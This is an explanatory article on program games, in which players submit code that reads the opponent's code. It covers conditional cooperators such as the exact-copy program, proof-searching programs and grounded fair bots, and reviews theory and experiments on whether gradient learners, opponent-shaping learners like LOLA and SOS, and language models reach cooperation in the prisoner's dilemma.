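# Can learning agents and language models find conditional cooperation in program games?

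## Games in which players submit programs

In a program game, also commonly called an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action for its own player. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Two self-interested players who would both defect if they chose directly can submit programs that cooperate with each other, and neither player then gains by submitting anything else. This result shows that such a pair of programs is stable, but it doesn't show whether a learner, such as a reinforcement learner adjusting numbers or a language model rewriting code, would ever arrive at one. Researchers began to test that much later.

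### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use what they call the traditional payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

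If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gives player 1 more in either case, so it is said to dominate cooperation. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

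Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to answer a defection with defection in a later round. If they play only one round, they cannot retaliate this way.

### Programs instead of actions

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Players 1 and 2 submit programs p₁ and p₂, which choose their actions in an ordinary game, called the base game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A computer runs p₁ with the text of p₂ as input, and p₂ with the text of p₁ as input. The outputs are the players' moves in the base game, so player i receives the payoff uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), in the notation of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The rules also have to cover programs that never finish. Tennenholtz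 avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops, while Oesterheld allows a default action, such as defection, for a program that does not halt.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by replacing only their own.

Program games differ strategically from the base game because the programs can read each other. If they could not, submitting a program would amount to choosing "cooperate" or "defect", and defection would still dominate. In the base game, defection yields 5 rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Both comparisons hold the opponent's action fixed. In a program game, a player who switches programs may also change the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the new one, so the dominance argument no longer covers every case.

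### Cooperation between exact copies

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz all describe it, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes.

If both players submit the exact-copy program, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other text while player 2 changes nothing, the texts differ and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the switch lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2. Player 1 cannot get the payoff of 5, because that requires an opponent that cooperates with a defector, and the exact-copy program never does. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and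 it yields mutual cooperation in a single round.

The program also defects against a copy of itself that has an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave two more examples in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: a stray space, and a version reordered as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The reordered version follows the same rule, but each program compares the opponent's text with its own and finds a difference. Both therefore defect, and the players get 1 each even though both meant to cooperate. Players could agree on a text beforehand, but those who work separately, perhaps years apart and on something more complicated than one if-statement, are unlikely to write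 identical programs.

One fix is to give the program a list of approved program texts. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object that the reasoning about whom to trust then happens outside the program, and that the program still cooperates only with opponents on the list. They wanted a program that could determine whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate.

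### Two sturdier conditional cooperators

A conditional cooperator is a program or policy that cooperates when it finds that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues build one out of mathematical proof. Their program searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent's program cooperates with it. If a proof exists it cooperates, and if none exists it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against it and find it cooperating. What two such programs do to each other looks circular, since each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's, but a theorem of logic due to Martin Löb settles the matter in favour of mutual cooperation. The two need not share a text or even a programming language. A search through all possible proofs need never end, so Critch, Dennis and Russell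 (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, work with a version that gives up after proofs of k characters; two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. How large is an open problem on the list of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*. The program has a weakness of another kind: it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, and so collects 3 where defection would have brought 5. (Barasz and colleagues give a variant that avoids this by also checking how the opponent treats a program that always defects.)

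*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes the grounded fair bot, which predicts its opponent's action by simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise it runs that program, giving it the grounded fair bot's own text as input, and copies the resulting action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if ε were zero, but each call has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so at ε = 0.05 a chain lasts twenty calls on average. The last call returns "cooperate", each earlier call copies that, and both programs cooperate with probability one. Against a program that always defects, the grounded fair bot defects with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, except that the grounded fair bot's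 earlier rounds are only simulated.

The value of ε has to stay small for a pair of grounded fair bots to be in equilibrium. Suppose a rival program defects only occasionally. Each defection against a cooperating bot gains it 2 (5 instead of 3). But with probability 1 − ε, the bot copies a defection it finds in simulation, and each copied defection lowers the rival's payoff by 3. With these payoffs, the gain outweighs the loss only when ε exceeds one third. Oesterheld's limit is two thirds because he uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5.

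Proof-searching programs and grounded fair bots suit different opponents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulating program only needs to run it. With three or more players, however, the grounded fair bot's simulations multiply and may never finish. Oesterheld shows that in the two-player game a proof-searching program and a grounded fair bot cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. The exact-copy program cooperates with neither. Calling these designs "sturdier" is informal. Oesterheld told Filan that the robustness in the title of his 2018 paper is an intuition rather than a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

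### Stable is not the same as reachable

The next table gives each row program's payoff against each column program in the prisoner's dilemma above, with ε = 0.05.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Exact copy | Grounded fair bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| **Exact copy** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Grounded fair bot** | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

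In the column for an opponent that always defects, no payoff exceeds 1. No other program could do better, because this opponent ignores what it reads. Two players who both submit "always defect" are therefore also in a program equilibrium, so transparency adds the cooperative equilibria without removing mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium in the program game, as a pair of programs that ignore their input.

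A learner that starts among defectors gains nothing by switching to the exact-copy program and loses 0.05 by switching to the grounded fair bot. A conditional cooperator has an advantage only once the other player's program responds to it. The last column shows another problem. Against a grounded fair bot, "always cooperate" earns 3, the same as another grounded fair bot would, so a learner has a reason to cooperate but no reason to do so conditionally. If it drops the condition, the other player can switch to defection and collect 5.

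There are many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently in the base game, provided each gets at least what they can guarantee themselves whatever the opponent does, which is 1 in this game. In one such equilibrium, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, so player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Both submit a text that specifies these roles and defects against any other text. Player 1 would get at most 1 by submitting a different text, and so has no reason to do so. Because program equilibria include mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many unequal levels of cooperation in between, the concept does not predict which outcome players will reach.

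Critch and colleagues distinguish the game between the programs from the game between their designers, and argue for studying how given programs interact whether or not the designers are in equilibrium. A learner, like a designer, has to find a program. It usually does so through small changes while another learner is also changing its program, and the result depends on how it learns. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, reports that simple gradient learners, which adjust their parameters in whatever direction raises their own payoff, always end in mutual defection. Two years later, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified no other published work on machine learning in program equilibrium, although the theory was by then almost forty years old.

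### What a player reads, and when

The word "program" covers several kinds of object that differ in transparency, meaning how much a player or program can learn about the opponent's decision procedure before acting. The original kind is source code, which a reader can compare character by character, run, or try to prove things about.

Hutter's players have numerical parameters instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, four numbers fully describe a player: the probability that it acts on a prediction of the opponent's action, and its probabilities of cooperating when it makes no prediction, when it predicts cooperation, and when it predicts defection. The grounded fair bot, for example, predicts the opponent's action and copies it with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise cooperates. Such parameters suit a gradient learner because a slight change in one of them changes behaviour only slightly. The exact-copy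 rule gives the learner no gradient to follow, since changing one character turns full cooperation into full defection. The weights of a neural network are also numerical parameters, but they are far more numerous and much harder to interpret.

A strategy can also be written in ordinary language. Cooper and colleagues mention program games in which people write prompts and language models carry them out, and Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and constitutions as programs. The action that results from an instruction such as "cooperate if the other side's instruction is fair" depends on who or what interprets it, so someone who reads only the instruction knows less about what the player will do than someone who has runnable code.

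The timing of the reading matters as much. In Tennenholtz's game, programs read each other during play, and players never see the opponent's program before submitting their own. Players can also read each other's programs between rounds and then rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner allow both kinds of reading, with language models as the players. They organise play in cycles called meta-rounds, in which the models submit programs, the programs play the base game, and the models may then revise them. Before each new meta-round, a model can inspect the opponent's previous code and the history of play. Once submitted, its program also receives the opponent's current code.

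Players who read each other's code between meta-rounds can sustain cooperation even if their programs read nothing. For example, two players could each submit "always cooperate" and plan to switch to "always defect" as soon as the other's code defects. They are playing an ordinary repeated game with programs as their moves, and the threat of defection in the next meta-round keeps them cooperating as long as neither thinks the current one is the last. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the base game also runs for ten rounds per meta-round, so a program can reciprocate past moves without reading the opponent's code. Cooperation under such rules could come from the threat of later defection, reciprocity within the base game, or programs reading each other. To attribute it to programs reading each other, an experimenter would need either a single submission and a one-round base game,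 or a comparison with an otherwise identical game in which programs cannot read each other.

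## What theory predicts about learning to cooperate conditionally

Conditional and unconditional cooperators get the same payoff against a conditional cooperator, and much of what theory predicts about learning in program games depends on how a learning rule treats this tie. Even a slight advantage for the unconditional program leads learners to gradually drop the condition, and defection then starts to yield a higher payoff. Cooperation can last if the conditional program has the advantage instead.

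Three standard models of learning treat the tie differently. In gradient ascent, which Hutter's players use, a player takes small steps that raise its payoff. In best-response dynamics, a player switches to whichever available program earns most against the opponent's current one. In replicator dynamics, programs that earn more than average become more common in a population. The examples below use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Unless a source is named, their figures are calculated directly from those payoffs and are not published results.

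### Mutual prediction as a formula

The four numbers that describe each of Hutter's players need symbols. Write s for the probability that player A predicts B's action, and v, c and d for A's probabilities of cooperating when it makes no prediction, predicts cooperation and predicts defection. If B cooperates with overall probability b, then A's overall probability of cooperating is

a = (1 − s)v + s[d + (c − d)b].

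The same formula gives b, with B's four numbers in place of A's and a in place of b. This is the two-action form of a general formula that Hutter derives by summing over every chain of predictions: A doesn't predict, A predicts a B that doesn't predict, A predicts a B that predicts an A that doesn't, and so on. He requires each player to skip predicting at least one time in a thousand, so every chain ends.

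We call the product s(c − d) "responsiveness" because it measures how much A's cooperation rises when B's does. It would be 1 for a perfect copier that always predicts and 0 for a player that ignores its opponent.

If both players have s = v = c = 0.95 and d = 0.05, each is a slightly noisy grounded fair bot. Both have a responsiveness of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and because they are identical, a = b. The formula becomes a = 0.095 + 0.855a, so a = 0.095/0.145, or about 66%. This is surprisingly low for two players that copy cooperation 95% of the time. It happens because a chain of predictions runs for twenty calls on average, and each link has a 5% chance of switching the action, so cooperation at the end of the chain often turns into defection on the way back.

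### Following the gradient

The two final actions are statistically independent, as Hutter notes, so A's expected payoff is 1 − a + 4b − ab. The middle column of this table shows what A earns when B is the noisy bot just described. The last column shows what A earns when B predicts only half the time but is otherwise the same.

| A's behaviour | B predicts 95% of the time | B predicts 50% of the time |
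|---|---|---|
| **Same four numbers as B** | 2.54 | 2.90 |
| **Always cooperate** | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| **Always defect** | 1.38 | 3.00 |

If B checks A often, A does best by dropping its condition and always cooperating. B then predicts cooperation whenever it checks, so an accidental defection doesn't set off further defections. Without noise, A's conditional and unconditional programs would do equally well against B, but noise gives the unconditional one an advantage. If B does the same and checks less often, however, A does best by always defecting.

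The formula also shows why a naive learner, which treats its opponent as fixed, gets nothing for being conditional. A's four numbers affect A's payoff only through a, the overall probability that A cooperates. Two versions of A that cooperate equally often against this B earn the same, even if one watches B closely and the other ignores it. What A's responsiveness does change is B's incentive to cooperate, and hence how B will learn. A naive learner leaves that out of its calculation. (An opponent-aware learner puts it back in.)

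A's incentive depends on B's responsiveness instead. For each unit by which A raises its own cooperation, it loses 1 + b, and for each unit by which B's cooperation rises in response, it gains 4 − a. A therefore benefits from cooperating slightly more when B's responsiveness exceeds (1 + b)/(4 − a). When both players cooperate with the same probability p, this threshold is (1 + p)/(4 − p). It is 1/4 when cooperation is rare, 3/7 when both cooperate half the time and 2/3 when cooperation is nearly complete, so with these payoffs sustaining cooperation requires more responsiveness than starting it. With Hutter's payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, the threshold is 1/3 however likely the players are to cooperate.

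In the example both players are at 0.855, well above the threshold, so each learner's gradient points towards more cooperation, which can come from changes in any of four probabilities, c, d, s and v. Hutter's learners adjust a parameter for each probability, and an S-shaped curve converts that parameter into a number between 0 and 1. At the starting values, the first step raises c most. For every 62 units of increase in c, d rises by about 33, s falls by 31 and v rises by 5. Raising c makes A more responsive, while raising d and lowering s make it less so, and at first these changes cancel almost exactly. But c started at 0.95 and can't pass 1, and its increase slows as the curve flattens near 1. Because d and s can keep changing, A's responsiveness then starts to fall.

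If s alone changes and the other numbers stay at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the gradient reverses to point towards defection once both players predict less than two thirds of the time.

None of this proves that two naive learners must slide that far. The push towards unconditional cooperation weakens as the learners cooperate more fully, and Hutter calls his account of the process heuristic. In his simulations, though, cooperation does decay when naive learners start near the grounded fair bot.

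The prospects from a neutral start are worse. If all four numbers are 0.5, then c equals d, so neither player responds to the other. Both face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and both gradients point towards defection. As cooperation disappears, learners also lose the information they would need to return to it, because c matters only when a player predicts cooperation, which rarely happens when both players defect.

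### If responsiveness is fixed

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a game in which players cannot stop responding to each other. Each player controls one number, θ, and cooperates with probability σ(θ + γθ′), where θ′ is the opponent's number, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and γ, the coupling, is a constant that the game's designer chooses. Raising θ makes a player more likely to cooperate. It also makes the opponent more likely to cooperate, by an amount that depends on γ.

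They prove that near θ = θ′ = 0, where both players cooperate half the time, selfish gradient ascent points towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold and towards defection if it is below. With T for the temptation payoff, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, the threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 3/7. With these payoffs, their more general expression for two players who cooperate equally often reduces to (1 + p)/(4 − p), the same threshold that responsiveness must exceed in Hutter's model. The two models have different parameters, but in both a selfish learner weighs the direct loss from cooperating against the opponent's reaction.

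Todorov and colleagues checked the threshold numerically in four games. They used 100 values of γ and 20 starting points near the middle for each value. The switch from defection to cooperation occurred close to the predicted threshold. A harsher prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 3, 2 and 0, raises the threshold to 5/7.

The theorem covers only the direction of the first steps. At γ = 0.7, well above 3/7, the state in which both players cooperate as much as the model allows isn't an equilibrium, because a player can gain about 1 by making a large enough change to θ. A learner that takes small steps may never discover this, so it can settle at an outcome that a player free to pick any θ would abandon. The previous section gave examples of the converse, equilibria that a learner may not reach.

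Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond, which is a harder problem. They gave each player a small neural network with one coefficient for its own parameter and another for the opponent's. Players that started with a ratio of 1.5 between the two, above the threshold, reached cooperative payoffs. Players that started with both coefficients at zero didn't reliably learn to cooperate, although the same network could have represented cooperation. Each condition had only five runs, but the result fits the earlier argument. When a player's own responsiveness makes it cooperate more, its payoff falls at first, and it benefits only if the other player later learns to cooperate.

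### Best response

Conditional cooperation can be difficult to learn even when players aren't limited to small steps. Suppose they can jump straight to any program on a short list: always defect, always cooperate, or a conditional cooperator that never makes a mistake. (A grounded fair bot approaches the conditional cooperator as ε goes to zero.) The entries are the row program's payoffs.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Conditional cooperator |
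|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose both players start by defecting, then take turns choosing a program that earns the most against the opponent's current one. Player A earns 1 whether it keeps defecting or switches to the conditional cooperator, so the first step towards cooperation depends on how A breaks a tie. If A switches, B earns 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating either conditionally or unconditionally, so B cooperates but faces a tie between the two kinds. If B chooses unconditional cooperation, A's best response is to defect for 5. B then earns 1 from either defection or conditional cooperation, the same tie A faced at the start.

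This path depends on how players break ties as well as on payoffs. If both players keep their current program whenever it ties for best, they stay in mutual defection or mutual conditional cooperation, whichever they start in. If they instead settle every tie with a fair coin, then in the long run a mover chooses always defect 40% of the time, the conditional cooperator 40% and always cooperate 20%. Both players cooperate in 40% of rounds, both defect in 40%, and one exploits the other in 20%.

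Because so much depends on ties, small changes to the programs matter a great deal. With ε = 0.05, a grounded fair bot earns 0.95 against a defector instead of 1, which breaks the first tie, so no designer leaves mutual defection. The second tie remains. If two designers with grounded fair bots settle ties by coin toss, one will eventually switch to an unconditional cooperator, the other will respond with a defector, and both will then defect for good. A small penalty for running the opponent's program would hurt cooperation even more, because it would favour the unconditional program at both ties.

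Barasz and colleagues' more suspicious variant also checks how its opponent treats a program that always defects, and it breaks the second tie the other way. It scores 5 against an unconditional cooperator, which scores 0, so dropping the condition no longer looks harmless. If two copies of the variant cooperate with each other, they keep doing so.

Whether they do cooperate is less certain once proof searches have a length limit. To approve of a copy of itself, the program has to prove that the copy defects against a defector, and the copy defects because its own search for a proof fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome depends on an open problem about how long a proof of such a failure has to be. Two copies of the length-limited version cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect if it doesn't. (Barasz and colleagues, with no limit on length, got round this by running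 the second check in a stronger set of axioms.)

### Replicator dynamics

In a population, defectors can supply the pressure that the best-response player lacked. The replicator equation, in the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of the population using program i, fᵢ is that program's average payoff against a randomly drawn opponent, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population.

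Take the three programs from the table above, with x for the share of unconditional cooperators, y for defectors and z for conditional cooperators. Their average payoffs are:

- always cooperate: 3 − 3y
- always defect: 1 + 4x
- conditional cooperator: 3 − 2y

The conditional cooperator's lead over the unconditional cooperator is y, the share of defectors, so it grows faster whenever there are any defectors. Its lead over the defector is 2(z − x), where z is the share of conditional cooperators and x is the share of unconditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators therefore grow faster than defectors exactly when they outnumber unconditional cooperators.

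A few conditional cooperators can spread among defectors because they do as well as the defectors in most encounters and better when they meet each other. With no unconditional cooperators present, the equation becomes dz/dt = 2z²(1 − z). The squared term makes the start very slow, because conditional cooperators rarely meet each other when there are few of them. Growing from 1% of the population to half takes about 51 units of time, and growing from 0.1% to half takes about 500. Grounded fair bots with ε = 0.05 lose a little to each defector they meet, so their share shrinks if it is below about 2.7% of the population.

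Once the defectors have gone, x + z = 1 and every program earns 3, so the replicator equation leaves the mix of conditional and unconditional cooperators unchanged. In a finite population, the mix can still change by chance, because there is no selection against dropping the condition. If a few defectors appear, they earn 1 + 4x while everyone else earns about 3, so they spread once more than half the population is unconditional. This threshold depends on the payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues use 3, 2, 0 and −1, for which the threshold is two thirds. One of the cooperative equilibria they list is exactly at this threshold, with two thirds unconditional cooperators and one third proof-searching conditional cooperators.

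An invasion doesn't have to be permanent, though. Defectors live off unconditional cooperators, whose share falls relative to that of the conditional ones for as long as the defectors remain. Eventually the conditional cooperators outnumber the unconditional ones, and the defectors start to lose ground. How bad things get in between follows from a quantity that the three-program equation keeps constant:

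y/z + 2x/z + 2 ln(z/x).

If a population starts with 60% unconditional cooperators, 40% conditional cooperators and a trace of defectors, the defectors climb to about 9% and then die out, leaving 38% unconditional cooperators. If it starts with 90% unconditional cooperators, the defectors reach 89% before dying out, and almost everyone left is a conditional cooperator.

Every starting mix that contains all three programs ends in cooperation. If the defectors' share didn't shrink toward zero, the ratio of conditional to unconditional cooperators would grow without limit, and defectors can't maintain their share against a population with that mix. The argument works only if conditional cooperators never err and the population is so large that a tiny share never becomes zero. Grounded fair bots with a positive ε could fall below the share they need to recover. In a small population, the last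 conditional cooperator could disappear.

### A program that nobody has found yet

The replicator equation multiplies each program's growth rate by its current share, so a program with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would do. A population that recovers from defection can do so because the modeler included conditional cooperators from the start. The same applies to the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which populations started with random shares of eight ready-made programs and all reached cooperation. These simulations tested selection among known programs, but not whether agents could find such programs themselves.

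The exact-copy program does very well if it is already among the available programs, but it is hard to find by trial and error. A best-response player who reaches a pair of exact copies has a strict reason to stay, since dropping the condition would lose the full 3. But a program of 100 characters, drawn from 64 symbols, has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible texts, and only one of them earns 3 against a given exact-copy opponent. A text with 99 correct characters does no better than one with none, so no gradient leads to the match, and the only feedback the learner gets before finding it favours defection.

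Cooper and colleagues point out that programs that simulate their opponents treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so a learner can succeed with many different program texts. Their results concern equilibria, however, not how players reach them. A grounded fair bot also has intermediate versions that copy the opponent only some of the time. But if both players start out defecting, a learner gains nothing from these versions until responsiveness passes 1/4, because below that the other player still does best by defecting. To get past 1/4, a learner has to be lucky, anticipate how its opponent will learn, or start above that level.

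### What has been proved

The closest result to a convergence theorem comes from evolutionary economics rather than from work on programs. *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 2007) studies players who mostly imitate existing strategies, only rarely introduce new ones, and can identify how an opponent will behave before they interact. It shows that when identification is perfect, the long-run outcome is efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. When identification is imperfect, the outcome is not fully efficient, but it gets closer to efficiency as the players' information becomes more accurate.

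This result goes further than the replicator argument because new strategies can enter. In the working paper, Levine and Pesendorfer (1999) show that there is a single long-run outcome if one strategy beats every other in pairwise contests. The exact-copy program appears to meet this condition against the simple programs considered above. An ordinary conditional cooperator would not, because it only ties with an unconditional cooperator. The theorem also applies in the limit as innovation becomes very rare, and a population could take an extremely long time to reach the long-run outcome. Its model of rare innovation in a population also does not describe two learners adjusting parameters or rewriting source code.

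Theorems about gradient methods mostly establish that learning converges, without showing that it converges to cooperation. Hutter cites a proof by Zhang and Lesser (2010) that players who anticipate each other's next gradient step converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if the steps are small enough. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. He also cites a proof by Letcher and colleagues (2018) that a more elaborate opponent-aware method converges to stable fixed points in a broad class of games. A game can have several such points, and the proof doesn't show that learning reaches the cooperative one. The theorem by Todorov and colleagues does favour cooperation, but only for the first steps from the middle and only when the designer has fixed the coupling high enough.

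There appears to be no published proof that two learners who start from defection or from random programs will reach conditional cooperation in the program version of the prisoner's dilemma, and no general proof that they won't. Hutter's finding that naive learners always end in mutual defection and Duclaux and colleagues' finding that mixed populations reach cooperation both come from simulations.

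## Experiments with gradient learners that predict each other

A naive learner gains nothing directly from responding to its opponent, so two naive learners that start out neutral both learn to defect. Hutter's study (2020, revised 2021) is the main experimental test of whether a different learning rule avoids this. His opponent-aware learners take into account how the opponent will update, and with a well-chosen setting they nearly always learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They do much worse in chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, and some pairs reach the worst outcome for both players.

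### The set-up

In each experiment, two learners play a one-shot game, adjust their parameters and play again, for 1,000 updates. Hutter ran 100 experiments for each setting. The four probabilities from the last section (s for predicting, and v, c and d for cooperating) each start close to one half, with a little random noise.

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. If A cooperates with overall probability a and B with overall probability b, A's expected payoff is 10 − 10a + 30b. Compared with full defection, full cooperation by A lowers A's expected payoff by 10 for any b, and full cooperation by B raises it by 30 for any a.

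Earlier experiments with opponent-aware learners used iterated games, in which two policies play many rounds before either learner updates. Hutter's policies play one round per update, so they have no past moves to reciprocate and can respond to an opponent only by predicting it.

### How an opponent-aware learner updates

A has parameters θ and expected payoff V, and B has parameters φ and expected payoff W. A naive learner changes θ by δ·∂V/∂θ, where δ is its learning rate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed a rule called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA learner tries to raise V(θ, φ + Δφ), its expected payoff after B's next update. It assumes that B is a naive learner, so Δφ = η·∂W/∂φ, where η is the learning rate that A attributes to B, which may differ from B's real rate.

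For small steps, the gradient that A follows has three terms:

- **Naive term**, ∂V/∂θ: how A's payoff changes with its own parameters if B stays put.
- **Anticipation term**, (∂²V/∂θ∂φ)·Δφ: a correction for the fact that B is about to move.
- **Shaping term**, η·(∂²W/∂θ∂φ)·(∂V/∂φ): how A can change the direction in which B moves.

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds*, an introduction to the method, explains the shaping term as the product of how much Alice's return depends on Bob's policy and how much Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy. Foerster and colleagues left the anticipation term out of their rule to concentrate on shaping, but Hutter keeps it.

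The next table shows A's first step when all four probabilities of both players are exactly one half and δ is 1. The figures are changes in the parameters behind the probabilities. Hutter doesn't report them, but they follow from his payoffs and formula.

| A's probability of cooperating | Naive | Anticipation | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With no prediction (v)** | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **After predicting cooperation (c)** | −0.63 | +0.29η | +2.64η |
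| **After predicting defection (d)** | −0.63 | −0.29η | −2.64η |

(All three terms are zero for s, because predicting makes no difference while v, c and d are equal.)

A naive learner lowers c and d by the same amount, so it stays unresponsive while it learns to defect. The shaping term raises c and lowers d, which makes A's cooperation depend on B's. Overall, c rises if η is above about 0.21. At η = 1, A's responsiveness rises from zero to about 0.4 in one step, and B's does the same. The threshold in this game is 1/3, so each agent now earns more by cooperating more.

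If the policies couldn't predict each other, LOLA would make no difference. Cooperating would lower B's payoff by 10 whatever A did, so A could not alter B's next step and the shaping term would be zero. Cooperation in Hutter's prisoner's dilemma therefore needs transparency both between the policies, which have to predict each other during play, and between the learners, which have to have enough information about each other to calculate the next update.

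The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the naive term by ten and the other two terms by a hundred. Hutter says he chose large payoffs so that anticipating the opponent's step would have a noticeable effect. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a learner with η = 1 would take its first step in the same direction as a learner with η = 0.1 does with Hutter's payoffs, and c would fall.

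### When both learners expect the other to yield

If both players use LOLA, the shaping term relies on a false assumption, because each learner treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022), which presents a more consistent version of the rule, identifies this inconsistency. A's calculation also assumes that B's next step responds to the change A is making now, but B won't see that change until the step after.

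Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show the harm with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem bicycle. The riders push forwards with forces x and y. Each loses (x + y)² because their forces conflict, and gains twice their own force. When x + y = 1, neither can gain by changing only their own force, and their losses add up to zero. Each LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. At a learning rate of 0.1, the LOLA riders settle at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9 per rider.

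Their remedy, stable opponent shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. The learner first adds the naive and anticipation terms, a combination called LookAhead. If the shaping term points against LookAhead, p becomes small enough that the total still points in broadly the same direction as LookAhead. p also shrinks towards zero when the naive gradients are nearly zero, so that the learners can converge. In the tandem game, SOS learners reach an average loss of zero.

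Letcher and colleagues also compared the learning rules in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LookAhead learners mostly defected, while LOLA and SOS learners mostly learned tit for tat. Cooperation was common only when learners tried to influence their opponent's next update as well as predict it.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Hutter kept the real learning rate δ at 1 and gave both learners the same assumed rate η, which he varied from 0.1 to 100. With η well below 1, LOLA learners behaved like naive ones and ended up always defecting. Mutual cooperation became more common as η rose, and was almost guaranteed when η was about 3. At much higher values, other outcomes returned, although mutual cooperation was still the most likely. Pairs of SOS learners and pairs with one learner of each kind gave much the same results.

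In the best setting, each learner therefore overestimates the other's learning rate about threefold. Hutter's intuition is that a low η removes the benefit of looking ahead, while a high η extrapolates the opponent's current gradient too far to give a good forecast. The factor of three is specific to this game and these payoffs, since the shaping term depends on both.

At η = 1, the learner that did better in each run averaged a final payoff of 29.19, and the other averaged 28.74. Those payoffs imply that the higher earner cooperated about 94.3% of the time and the lower earner about 95.4%. Hutter sorted the learners by payoff, so some payoff gap is inevitable, but their policies also differed clearly. Both almost always cooperated after predicting cooperation, but the higher earner often defected in the rare cases where it made no prediction. The lower earner skipped the prediction more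 often and sometimes cooperated even after predicting defection.

Hutter attributes the difference to the drift towards unconditional cooperation described in the last section. If A drifts this way, B can occasionally defect unpunished when it acts without predicting. The shaping term then keeps A from drifting further, because B would defect more if A checked any less. B has few chances to collect the 40 because it still predicts most of the time. Small differences in the starting parameters determine which learner takes which role.

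The learners' payoffs also fluctuated considerably even after 200 updates, which Hutter takes as a sign that they were still trying to take advantage of each other. Average cooperation was high and lasted until the experiment ended at 1,000 updates, but we can't tell from this whether it would last indefinitely.

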